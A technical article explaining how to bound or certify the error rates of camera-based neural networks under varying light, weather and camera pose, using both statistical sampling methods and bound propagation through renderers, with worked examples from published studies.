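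A car's vision network meets many combinations of light, weather and viewpoint, and will almost certainly get some of them wrong. A verifier that only checks whether an error exists will therefore find one in good and bad networks alike. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that most applications have an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of an error is below that level. An assessor can also use this probability to tell good networks from bad ones, and can compare it with a target such as one missed sign in a million.

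The method also has the advantage of needing only images and the system's outputs, so the renderer can simulate reflections, lens blur and compression, and the system under test can include all the processing after the network. An assessor can render a car's whole approach to a sign as one trial and record whether the car ever registers the sign. This accounts for the car's memory of signs it has already detected, which a proof about single frames does not. *3DB* (2021) describes an earlier use of the same tools, a rendering framework that helps developers find the scene changes that mislead a model.

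### The procedure

The assessor first chooses which parameters to vary. For a stop sign, these might be the camera pose, the height and direction of the sun, cloud and rain, the gloss of the sign's surface, and the position and size of a sticker. Everything else stays fixed, so the result doesn't cover changes to it.

The assessor next chooses the distribution D of these parameters. Its limits should follow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For an aircraft that finds the runway by camera, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) specifies that the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and it is a clear day. These limits don't determine how often each position in the cone occurs, so the assessor has to decide that too.

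The definition of a failure needs the same care. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) bases its definition on stopping distance. In its simulated driving tests, the average confidence of a group of networks had to exceed 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the object, its stopping distance on a dry road. A first detection at 20 m would therefore be a failure, even though an ordinary accuracy test would count it as a success.

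The assessor then fixes the number of trials n, draws n independent sets of parameters from D, renders them, runs the system and counts the failures. The Clopper–Pearson formula converts the count into an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, the result might be that under D, the system fails in at most 0.1% of conditions, at 99% confidence. This result is only meaningful together with D, the renderer and the definition of failure.

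### What plain sampling costs

Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 error-free renders. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 4.6 million, or 53 days at one render per second. The renders don't depend on each other, so a thousand machines could finish the larger test in 77 minutes. Simulating whole approaches takes more rendering. If each trial is a five-second video at 30 frames a second, 4,600 trials need 690,000 images, or eight days on one machine.

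Even a target failure rate of 1 in a million frames may be too high, because at 30 frames a second it allows about one wrong frame every nine hours.

A test that tolerates no failures also rejects many good models. If the target failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and a model's true probability is 1 in 10,000, the model still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,600 renders. A test that allows up to five failures in 13,100 renders supports the same bound, and the same model passes it 99.8% of the time. The assessor has to set the number of renders and the failure limit in advance, because adding renders until the result looks good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

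Measuring a small probability takes far more renders than bounding it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the standard deviation of a single trial, divided by the failure probability p, is √((1 − p)/p). Averaging over n trials divides this by √n. An estimate with a standard error of 10% of p therefore takes about 100/p renders, or 100 million when p is 1 in a million.

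### Drawing dangerous conditions more often

Most of those renders show easy scenes. Importance sampling draws conditions suspected of causing failures more often than they occur under D, then corrects for this afterwards. If the assessor draws a low sun ten times as often as under D, each failure with a low sun counts as a tenth of a failure. In general, each failure gets the weight D(θ)/D′(θ), where D′ is the distribution used for sampling. The weighted average has the right expected value, but the Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies because the results are no longer a simple count.

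Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that does apply. They draw a share q of the conditions from a region where an earlier search found failures and the rest from D. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − q). If the n weighted results have average Z and sample variance V, then with confidence 1 − α

p ≤ Z + √( 2V · ln(2/α) / n ) + 7 · ln(2/α) / ( 3(n − 1)(1 − q) )

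The method was tested on control problems without cameras. In a million simulated flights of a small drone, it bounded the failure probability at 0.0138, while plain sampling gave a bound of 0.0143. The true probability was about 0.0137, so although the two bounds were close, the method reduced the error from about 0.0006 to 0.0001.

The formula is less helpful for very rare failures. At 99% confidence, its last term is at least 12.4/n, however well the search has located the failures, while n error-free plain trials give a bound of 4.6/n. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in a million would therefore take more than 12 million weighted trials, compared with 4.6 million plain ones. The weighted bound suits a model that fails occasionally, when the assessor wants an accurate estimate of its failure rate.

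Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates if the search misses a cause of failure. Bai and colleagues describe a case with two separate failure regions of similar probability and a sampling distribution centred on only one. Most runs never reach the other region, so their estimates are too low. Occasionally a run does reach it, and that one failure gets an enormous weight. Dietrich and colleagues' method limits the weights, which prevents this, and their bound stays valid, but failures in the missed region turn up no more often than under plain sampling. Bai and colleagues find all the regions by solving a series of optimisation problems. That requires Gaussian inputs and a piecewise linear network, so it doesn't work for a renderer treated as a black box.

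### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multi-level splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score s that measures how close the model came to an error. For a stop sign, s can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of "stop". It is negative when the model is right and zero or higher when it fails. Webb and colleagues place thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 on the way to failure and write

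P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

Suppose there are six levels, each with probability 0.1. The assessor renders 10,000 random scenes and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, perhaps those with a low sun or a distant sign. The lowest score among them becomes L₁. The assessor copies these scenes to bring the number back to 10,000, then puts each copy through a chain of small random changes, such as lowering the sun a little or moving the camera back. The assessor rejects any change that takes the score below L₁ and applies a further rule to keep the scenes in the proportions that D gives them. The highest-scoring tenth of the new scenes sets L₂, and the process repeats. If the sixth threshold reaches zero, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

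One of the original tests of splitting checked 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated, while plain sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion samples. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. Another test made random changes to the pixels of images given to a classifier with about two million parameters. There, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

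Splitting needs many renders because every small change to a scene requires a new image. Webb and colleagues used chains of up to 1,000 changes in most of their tests. In the example, refilling the set five times with 10,000 scenes and 1,000 changes each takes 50 million renders, about eleven times as many as an error-free plain test for the same probability. Chains of 100 changes would need 5 million. Splitting gives the assessor an estimate rather than just a limit. Under ideal conditions the estimate's standard error is about 7%, and plain sampling would need about 185 million renders to match it. The advantage grows as failures get rarer. For a probability of 1 in a billion, splitting with chains of 1,000 changes takes 80 million renders, while an error-free plain test takes 4.6 billion.

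Splitting loses the finite-sample guarantee. The estimate is unbiased only if the scenes at each level are perfect draws from D above the threshold and the score varies continuously. Real chains are finite and start from copies of the same survivors, so the scenes resemble each other and an assessor can't apply the binomial bound at each level. Webb and colleagues repeated their runs 30 times and saw very little variation, but repetition doesn't reveal an error that all runs share.

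Such an error could arise if a failure has no warning signs. For example, glare at one exact angle might make the model confidently wrong, even though it is confidently right at neighbouring angles. There may be no survivors near that angle among the 1,000, so the chains may never reach it. The method stops when its estimate falls below a chosen minimum and then reports zero. That zero is only a statistical estimate, although any failure the method finds is a definite counterexample in the renderer.

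### Bounds from the size of the margin

Pass-or-fail counting discards how far the model was from an error. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, use this information to get tiny bounds from a few thousand samples. For one image, let d be half the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability when a random transformation alters the image. If Z is below d, the label can't change. For any t > 0, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality then gives

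P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[eᵗᶻ] / eᵗᵈ

If Z nearly always stays far below d, a large t makes the right-hand side very small.

The inequality is rigorous, but the expectation E[eᵗᶻ] is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it. They draw 30 batches of 200 transformations, compute the bound for 500 values of t in each batch, and keep the smallest bound from each. They then take the largest of these 30 bounds and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. With these 6,000 draws, they report bounds as low as 10⁻¹⁰. Establishing a bound that low by counting errors alone would require 46 billion error-free draws.

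The bound loses its strict guarantee when it is estimated from a sample. The paper's theorem limits the chance that the calculated bound is too low, but it assumes that the standard deviation of eᵗᶻ is about as large as its mean. A model violates this assumption if, for example, its probabilities stay constant in 99.99% of conditions and jump by more than d in the rest. All 6,000 draws miss the jump 55% of the time. Every observed Z is then zero, so the calculated bound is practically zero although the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and the assessor can't detect the problem from the sample. For large t, the standard deviation in this example is about 100 times the mean. With 100 in place of 1, the theorem only limits the chance that the bound is too low to 99.4%. The theorem also assumes a fixed t, whereas the procedure picks the best of 500 values after seeing the data.

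Without assumptions about the distribution, 6,000 error-free draws support an upper bound of 0.077% on the failure rate at 99% confidence. Any tighter bound depends on the assumption. The published results give slight evidence of a problem. For combined changes of scale and brightness, Pautov and colleagues certified 10.4% of CIFAR-10 images for an ordinarily trained network, but only 10.2% survived a test on a grid of transformations. On handwritten digits, the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. These differences amount to one or two images out of 500, and failures confined to a tiny part of the range could also explain them.

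The method still has practical merits. It tests the original network without smoothing, and in most experiments the certified share is a little below the share that survived the grid. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, 64.6% were certified at the 10⁻¹⁰ level and 73.4% survived the grid. The certified share is therefore a useful estimate for comparing models, but an assessor should not quote it as a bound without qualification. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) raise a similar objection to approximate probabilistic methods in general. They think these methods may overstate robustness, and they recommend exact hypothesis tests.

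*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that a tail probability estimated from a sample is not a finite-sample guarantee. To obtain one, it adds the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz correction, which bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution. For 6,000 draws at 99% confidence, the correction adds about two percentage points to the estimate, so for rare failures it gives a much weaker bound than counting failures directly.

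### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses measured quantities too, but it makes no assumption about their distribution. The assessor draws m conditions and computes a score for each, for example how far the output moved. If the scores in ascending order are S₁ to Sₘ, the threshold is Sₗ with

l = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

A new score from the same source is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds if the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, because the new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1.

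This probability averages over the choice of calibration conditions as well as the new one. An assessor who has already drawn the calibration set needs a second probability to judge how good that set is. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives both. With 8,000 samples and the second-highest score as the threshold, at least 99.9% of new scores fall within the threshold, with 99.7% confidence. The confidence comes from the same binomial bound as before. Only one of the 8,000 calibration scores exceeds the threshold, and if the true share of scores above it were 0.1% or more, a count that low would occur at most 0.3% of the time.

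Hashemi and colleagues applied this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Their method treats the network's entire output as one trial, because separate guarantees for each pixel would be useless. A street image of 720 × 960 pixels has 691,200 pixels, and a 0.1% chance of error at each one adds up to far more than 100%. The method encloses the outputs of 4,000 random perturbations in a convex region, then uses conformal prediction to find how far that region must expand to contain new outputs. A pixel counts as robust if its label is the same throughout the expanded region.

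The tests covered 200 images for each of several settings, with networks of 5 to 15 million parameters. One verification took an average of 18.3 minutes for street scenes, 5.6 for chest X-rays and 9.8 for eye scans. The team perturbed the images digitally, by darkening bright pixels or adding limited noise to the whole image. The conformal step doesn't require digital perturbations, so rendered scenes could replace them. However, a pixel labeled "robust" may still change under the 0.1% of perturbations that the guarantee leaves out.

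Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to physical conditions in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They studied how much a slightly displaced camera changes the commands of a simulated robot arm that puts a bowl in a drawer. They drew each camera offset uniformly, within 1 degree for roll, pitch and yaw and within 1 mm in each direction. They calibrated on 200 starting positions of the task and tested on another 100, each with one random camera offset. The score was the largest change in any movement command over 16 moments of the task.

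With ordinary training, the median 99% threshold over three training runs was 0.191 in the units of the commands. A new training method, which propagates bounds through the last part of the network and penalises wide ones, reduced the median to 0.111. Between 99% and 100% of the test scores stayed within the thresholds. The guarantee limits how much the commands change, but a change within the limit could still make the robot drop the bowl.

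With only 200 starting positions, the threshold is again the second-highest score, and the two-part formula gives about 60% confidence that it covers 99% of new cases. At 99% confidence, it covers 96.7%. The average guarantee of 99% is also correct, but an assessor may mistake it for the stronger guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly warn that, for a fixed calibration set, their quick check for smoothed classifiers can exceed its stated limit on false approvals.

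### The choice of distribution

Every number so far depends on the distribution D. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with TaxiNet, a Boeing network for guiding aircraft on taxiways. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. If one image in ten is dark, the overall failure rate is 12.5%, and if half are dark, it is 27.4%. The network and renderer are the same in both cases, and drawing more samples cannot show which figure is right.

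A bound calculated under D can still be used for another distribution, such as the conditions in service, if no condition is more than c times as likely there as under D. The failure probability in service is then at most c times the bound. For example, a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 100 if low sun is ten times as common as the assessor assumed. No such c exists if D leaves out a condition that occurs in service.

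Watson and colleagues model bright and dark conditions separately instead of pooling them, then bound the chance of an error for sequences in which the conditions change in an unknown order. An assessor who renders scenes can do something similar by dividing the conditions into, say, ten groups and certifying each one. To show with 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in all ten groups, the assessor needs about 6,900 error-free renders per group, or 69,000 in total. The bound then holds for any mixture of the ten groups, but it still depends on the distribution of conditions within each group.

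Even a careful specification can produce unrealistic scenes. LARD, a set of synthetic runway images, came with a written operational design domain. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that sampling positions from the original approach cone still led to unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how models would perform in service. The new version narrows the cone and divides it into segments.

Weather is difficult to reduce to parameters. Even for rain, a single intensity in millimetres per hour may not be enough. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that for artificial rain on a test track, a reading at one point doesn't describe what a moving sensor encounters. It instead describes the rain as a sequence of local states along the car's path, each with its own intensity and distribution of drop sizes and speeds. A renderer that draws one intensity per scene leaves out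 this variation, so the failure count can't show whether the variation affects how often the model fails.

### Independent samples

A simulator can draw each condition independently, which avoids the dependence between neighbouring video frames. Renders are still dependent if they share assets. For example, 4,600 renders that use the same 20 street models contain thousands of independent sun positions but only 20 streets, so the bound on the failure rate applies only to those streets.

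*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* assigned whole runways to either training or validation because images of the same runway were so similar. This left 1,458 validation images from five runways. If a model made no errors on them, treating the images as independent would give an upper bound of 0.32% on its failure rate at 99% confidence. But there are only five trials for estimating the chance that a new runway causes errors, so the upper bound on that chance is 60%.

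The remedy is to count each independent unit as one trial. Huang and colleagues scored each starting position by the worst of its 16 moments, so 3,200 related states counted as 200 trials. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) treats a complete sequence of observations and object movements as one calibration example, and counts a missing prediction as an infinite error. Its guarantee covers all the chosen times in a new sequence together, but only on average over sequences from the same source, not for any particular scene.

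## Proving bounds through the renderer itself

Random views can miss a narrow failure. Suppose a camera circles an object and the classifier errs only within one particular tenth of a degree. A thousand random views have a 76% chance of missing that angle, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Bound propagation avoids this problem by computing limits on every pixel that hold for all camera poses in a range, then carrying those limits through the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no pose in the range causes an error.

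Unlike smoothing, this method certifies the original network and doesn't depend on chance. But the assessor needs full access to the network and the renderer, and the method must bound every step of both. Verification tools for neural networks already handle additions, multiplications and the usual network layers. Bounding a renderer has also required new mathematics for the steps that work out which object is in front and, in some renderers, invert matrices.

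### From identical images to interval images

A small enough camera movement may not change a digital image at all, because every corner of every object stays in the same pixel. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, used this to divide space into regions within which a camera always captures the same image, so that one run of the network covers a whole region. They checked whether a simulated road-following drone could hit an obstacle from any starting point in a given area. The basic method worked in scenes of about 100 triangles, the flat pieces from which computer graphics builds objects, but finding the regions took too much computation in complex scenes.

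*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) then allowed the images within a region to differ. An interval image stores a range for each colour channel of each pixel, for example a red value between 40 and 90. It is sound if every image the camera could capture from the region fits within the ranges. The renderer computes the possible colours and depths of each triangle at each pixel and merges the triangles by depth. If either of two triangles could be in front, the range has to include both colours.

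The network receives the interval image and returns every direction it might output, such as left or straight on. Each direction leads to a new region of positions, where the process repeats. If a branch touches an obstacle, the collision may be real or may appear only because the ranges are too wide. The method traces back from the obstacle to the starting positions that could lead to it, splits them into smaller regions and checks again. It handled scenes with tens of thousands of edges, though only for an ideal pinhole camera that always faces the same way.

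*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) gives a deterministic guarantee for scenes made of dense point clouds, like those used in camera motion smoothing. The method divides the projection of the points finely enough to cover all the pixels and bounds each pixel value with linear functions of the camera movement. For small movements in the MetaRoom scenes, it needed less computation than smoothing.

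### How splats and radiance fields produce a pixel

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, extended bound propagation to two kinds of scene that software can reconstruct from photographs. The first consists of Gaussian splats, fuzzy coloured blobs that each have a centre, a three-dimensional shape, a colour c and an opacity o. To colour a pixel at position u, the renderer projects every blob onto the image, where blob i has a centre μᵢ and a 2 × 2 matrix Sᵢ that describes its shape. It then computes the blob's opacity at that pixel:

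aᵢ = oᵢ · exp( −½ · (u − μᵢ)ᵀ · Sᵢ⁻¹ · (u − μᵢ) )

The opacity is highest at the blob's centre and fades with distance. The renderer sorts the blobs from front to back and blends their colours:

colour = Σᵢ aᵢ · cᵢ · (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

The last factors are the share of light from blob i that gets past the blobs in front of it.

The second kind of scene is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. The renderer follows a ray from the camera through each pixel, runs the network at a fixed number of points along the ray, converts the densities to opacities, and blends the colours with the same formula.

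### Carrying a range of poses through the renderer

When the camera pose is only known to lie in a range, every quantity in these formulas has a range too. Simple intervals widen quickly because they ignore how the quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Ji and colleagues therefore bound most operations with linear functions of the pose, using CROWN, an existing tool for verifying neural networks. For an exponential curve, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve and the lower line is a tangent. CROWN combines such lines step by step into bounds on each pixel. Three operations in the renderers needed new methods.

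The opacity formula contains the inverse of the matrix Sᵢ. The usual method divides by the determinant, which gives huge bounds when the determinant could be close to zero. Ji and colleagues instead take a reference matrix X₀ from within the range, invert it once, and correct the result with a series:

X⁻¹ ≈ X₀⁻¹ · (I + Δ + Δ² + … + Δᵏ), where Δ = −(X − X₀) · X₀⁻¹

The series uses only additions and multiplications, which are easier to bound. If ‖Δ‖ is below 1, the error is at most ‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖), and the method widens the bounds by that amount. In a small example, the width of the bounds fell from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 observed by trying individual matrices.

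Long, thin blobs remain a problem because their matrices are almost impossible to invert. In an example from Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of *Abstract Rendering* that covers only splats, the bounds on one matrix entry are 0.3158 and 0.3196 before inversion and 37.9 and 51.9 after it. They obtained much tighter bounds by rebuilding the scene with a penalty on thin blobs. The certificate then covers the rebuilt scene, so an assessor would need to check that the penalty has not made the scene less accurate.

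Sorting causes a different kind of error. Suppose two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the second is always exactly one unit farther away than the first. If the camera's position is uncertain by one unit either way, the two ranges of depth overlap. A method that looks only at those ranges has to allow for both orders, and it puts the brightness of the pixel between 0.6 and 1.2, where 1 is pure white. The true value is always 0.9. Ji and colleagues replace sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs. The share of light that blob i gets past the others becomes

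Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · [dᵢ > dⱼ])

where d is depth and the bracket equals 1 if blob j is nearer than blob i and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two depths doesn't depend on the camera's position, so the bound is exactly 0.9. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of blobs, and 50,000 blobs form 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The software saves memory by processing the image in small tiles and the blobs in batches.

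The third problem is the long product of opacities in the blending formula. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with one colour channel and five samples along a ray. From front to back, the colours are 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the opacities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, each uncertain by 0.1. Separately bounding the light that gets past each sample puts the pixel between 0.780 and 1.029. The front sample's opacity appears in all five terms, and the separate bounds allow it to be high in one term and low in another.

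The remedy is to write the sum in nested form:

colour = a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁) · ( a₂c₂ + (1 − a₂) · ( a₃c₃ + … ) )

The calculation starts at the back, and each step introduces only one new opacity. The last sample contributes between 0 and 0.1. Adding the fourth gives a range of 0.56 to 0.73, and adding the third gives 0.73 to 0.85. The second gives 0.84 to 0.94, and the first gives the final range of 0.826 to 0.926. In this example the bound is exact, apart from rounding, because each opacity can reach its worst value independently of the others. Ten thousand random draws gave a range of 0.831 to 0.922, so sampling missed both extremes.

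The nested form works only if the order of the samples is known. Points along a ray keep their order, but a moving camera can change which splat is in front. This is the main reason bounds are tighter for radiance fields than for splats. In one test, the camera turned by up to 5.7 degrees while facing a Lego bulldozer. The average gap between the lower and upper colour of a pixel was 0.40 for the radiance field and 0.51 for the splats, on a scale where the distance from black to white is 1.73. Sampled views gave a gap of 0.22, and the true gap lies between that and the bounds.

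### A camera circling an airplane

Ji and colleagues then passed the bounded images through a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images. In each test, a virtual camera made a full circle around one object at a fixed distance and height. For the splat model of an airplane, they divided the circle into 62,832 intervals and certified 74.5% of them in about 19 hours. They found errors in only 4.0% of the intervals when they tested random views within them, so many of the uncertified intervals may be safe.

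Each interval covers about 0.006 degrees, or about 4 mm of camera movement at a distance of 40 m. The computer took about one second for each. There are no errors anywhere in a certified interval, and adjacent certified intervals join into longer ranges without gaps. Side views of the airplane and the car were the easiest to certify because they show more of the object or its distinctive features.

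In a second set of tests, the camera moved along a straight line and the network was an object detector based on YOLO2. An interval passed if the detector was guaranteed to draw a box around the object with confidence above a set threshold.

| Object and type of scene | Classifier, full circle: share certified | Detector, straight line: share certified |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 74.5% | 51.4% over 6 m |
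| Car, splats | 76.7% | not tested |
| Truck, splats | 31.9% | 42.4% over 1 m |
| Airplane, radiance field | 22.8% | 80.4% over 3.5 m |
| Car, radiance field | 42.1% | not tested |
| Truck, radiance field | not tested | 71.0% over 1.5 m |

The detector scored higher on radiance fields than on splats, but the test was easier because the confidence threshold was 0.12 for radiance fields and about 0.45 for splats. A real system might ignore a detection with a confidence of 0.12. The classifier scored low on the radiance-field airplane because it misread most views of it. The truck had the weakest result among the splats, and the classifier recognised it reliably only from some directions, mainly the front left.

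A third network estimated the camera's position relative to the object, and an interval passed if the error stayed within 20%. Ji and colleagues certified 23.3% of the intervals for the splat airplane and 22.2% for the splat truck.

The tests that compared the bounds with sampled views used small images, from 50 × 50 to 160 × 160 pixels, and computing the bounds for one range of camera movement took between 4 and 43 minutes. Ji and colleagues list three limitations: the method takes longer than sampling, it assumes that the reconstructed scene matches reality, and it bounds each pixel separately. The second matters most for a physical attack because, as with point clouds, a proof about a clean model doesn't cover a sticker on the real sign.

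The method can let the scene vary as well as the camera. In one test, Li, Ji and colleagues let the red component of two trees vary by up to 0.5, half of its full range, and in another they moved the trees by up to 1 m. The computed bounds contained the resulting images. A certificate could in principle cover a sticker in the same way, by letting the blobs under it take any colour. However, the tests with varying scenes didn't include a classifier.

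### Flat signs and runways

A traffic sign is flat, and so are a runway and the markings on a road. For a flat surface, the effect of a camera movement on the picture has an exact formula, a plane-to-plane mapping called a homography, and a verifier can do without a three-dimensional model. Durand and colleagues use the standard form

H = K · (R − t · nᵀ / d) · K⁻¹

K holds the focal length and image centre, R and t describe the camera's rotation and shift, n is the direction perpendicular to the flat surface, and d is the distance from the camera to the surface's plane. The term with t shrinks as d grows, because shifting the camera changes the image less when the surface is far away.

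To find the new colour of a pixel, the method applies the inverse of H and looks up the resulting position in the original picture. Suppose the camera only turns sideways, by an angle ψ, and the pixel is on the middle row at an angle α from the centre of the view. The horizontal position to look up is then

u₀ = x_c + f · tan(α + ψ)

where x_c is the image centre and f the focal length. This position usually falls between pixels, so the method averages the four nearest. The colour of each pixel thus becomes a known function of the camera movement, though often a wavy one.

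The method next encloses this curve between straight lines. It divides the range of movement into a few parts, computes the curve at several points in each, and fits one line just below those points and another just above them. The curve may cross a line between the points, so these first bounds aren't sound.

Lipschitz optimisation repairs them. Let J be the amount by which the lower line exceeds the curve, and let L be a limit on how fast J can change. Between two points κ₁ and κ₂, J is then at most

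( J(κ₁) + J(κ₂) ) / 2 + L · (κ₂ − κ₁) / 2

For example, suppose L is 0.2 per degree, the points are half a degree apart, and J is 0.01 at one and 0.03 at the other. Then J can't exceed 0.07 anywhere between them. If that bound is too imprecise, the method halves the interval and repeats the calculation. Once the method has found the largest value of J to within a small tolerance, it lowers the line by that value plus the tolerance, so the whole line lies below the curve. The upper line works the same way.

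The proof relies on L being large enough, since otherwise a line can still cross the curve and the certificate may be false. Durand and colleagues derive L from the homography formula, which has no sudden jumps for small camera turns. In April 2026 they corrected their code, which had left out one term of L.

The method improves on earlier work that handled only two-dimensional transformations, such as rotating a picture. For rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, it cut the time per image from 910 to 99 seconds. The bounds then go to VENUS, a verifier that keeps searching for a definite answer if its first result is inconclusive.

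Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification, on 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the share of images they certified for rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to 1 m.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
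| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Results are best for roll and sideways movement, which under the paper's assumptions only rotate or slant the picture. Networks often see such changes in training. The traffic-sign network received no certificates. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of its cases, which leaves them undecided, but earlier studies had already found such networks vulnerable to small pixel changes.

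The certified share also falls quickly as the range grows. For the digits, it was 76% for yaw of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. Turning a camera brings in surroundings that the original picture doesn't contain, so the missing area has to be filled in. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when they filled it with black and 42% with a reflection of the picture. Reflection didn't help the traffic-sign network.

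The last test used a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The network had reasonable accuracy on images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, but it was not trained for robustness. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of the test images for shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. For an aircraft 100 m above the ground, a 10 cm shift should move the runway by only a small fraction of a pixel at that resolution. Either many of the images are very close to the classifier's decision boundary or the bounds are much wider than the real change, but the percentages alone don't show which.

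The formula assumes a flat scene, known lens distortion and nothing in front of the surface. When the camera only turns, the formula is also correct for scenes with depth, because near and far objects shift together. When the camera moves sideways, the formula is correct only for the surface. Houses behind a stop sign should shift less than the sign does, but the formula moves them as if they were in the same plane as the sign. Cropping the picture tightly around the sign reduces this error. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the certificate covers a camera moving in front of a print of the photograph, not a camera moving around the real dog.

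### Why bounding pixels separately loosens the result

An interval image contains every combination of values within its pixel ranges, including many that no camera could capture. For example, if a white sign has a black stripe one pixel wide and the camera's movement carries the stripe across ten pixels, each of those pixels is black in some images and white in others, so its range runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Exactly one of the ten is black in every real image, so their average brightness is always 0.9. But the interval image also includes a sign with no stripe and one with all ten pixels black, so the bounds on the average run from 0 to 1. These bounds don't help certify a network that depends on this average.

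This is a milder form of the pixel ball's problem. The ranges are narrow where the scene is plain and wide along edges, which a network uses to recognise letters and shapes. In four of the nine splat tests of camera movement by Ji and colleagues, at least one pixel's bounds ran from black to white.

Linear bounds can preserve some of the information about how pixels vary together. If the bounds on two pixels both depend on the yaw angle, a verifier can require the angle to be the same for both. Durand and colleagues modified VENUS to use the bounds this way, while Ji and colleagues' method does not account for how neighbouring pixels vary together.

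Dividing the range of poses into smaller parts also tightens the bounds. If the stripe moves by a tenth of a pixel, two pixels change by a tenth of their range and the other eight stay the same. Li, Ji and colleagues tested a reconstruction of a real garden without dividing the range. For a 5 cm shift, the average gap between the lower and upper colour bounds was 1.10, compared with 0.08 in sampled views. When they moved a camera by up to 10 m past a row of trees, using 200 parts instead of 100 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but raised the computing time from 48 to 82 minutes.

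### The cost of each extra parameter

Dividing the range works well for one parameter, but each additional parameter multiplies the number of parts. The airplane test needed 62,832 intervals for a single angle. If the camera's height also varied and needed 100 steps, the same computer would take about 79 days. Another 100 steps for distance would raise that to nearly 22 years. By contrast, the number of random renders needed to bound a failure probability doesn't depend on how many parameters vary.

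Using fewer, larger parts makes the bounds too loose. Li, Ji and colleagues tested a street scene with all six pose numbers varying at once, by 1 cm in position and 0.06 degrees in angle. At 48 × 48 pixels, the average gap was 0.69, compared with 0.04 in sampled views. Doubling the ranges raised it to 1.19, more than two thirds of the distance from black to white.

A verifier can save some of this work by choosing which parameters to split based on how they affect the controller's actions, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does. The paper notes that the parameter with the widest range is often the wrong one to split when the controller takes images as input, because each parameter affects the pixels differently.

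Simpler scenes also make bounds easier to prove. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) treats a picture as a few separate objects, moves each with its own formula, and blends them back into one image. It tests this approach on standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart.

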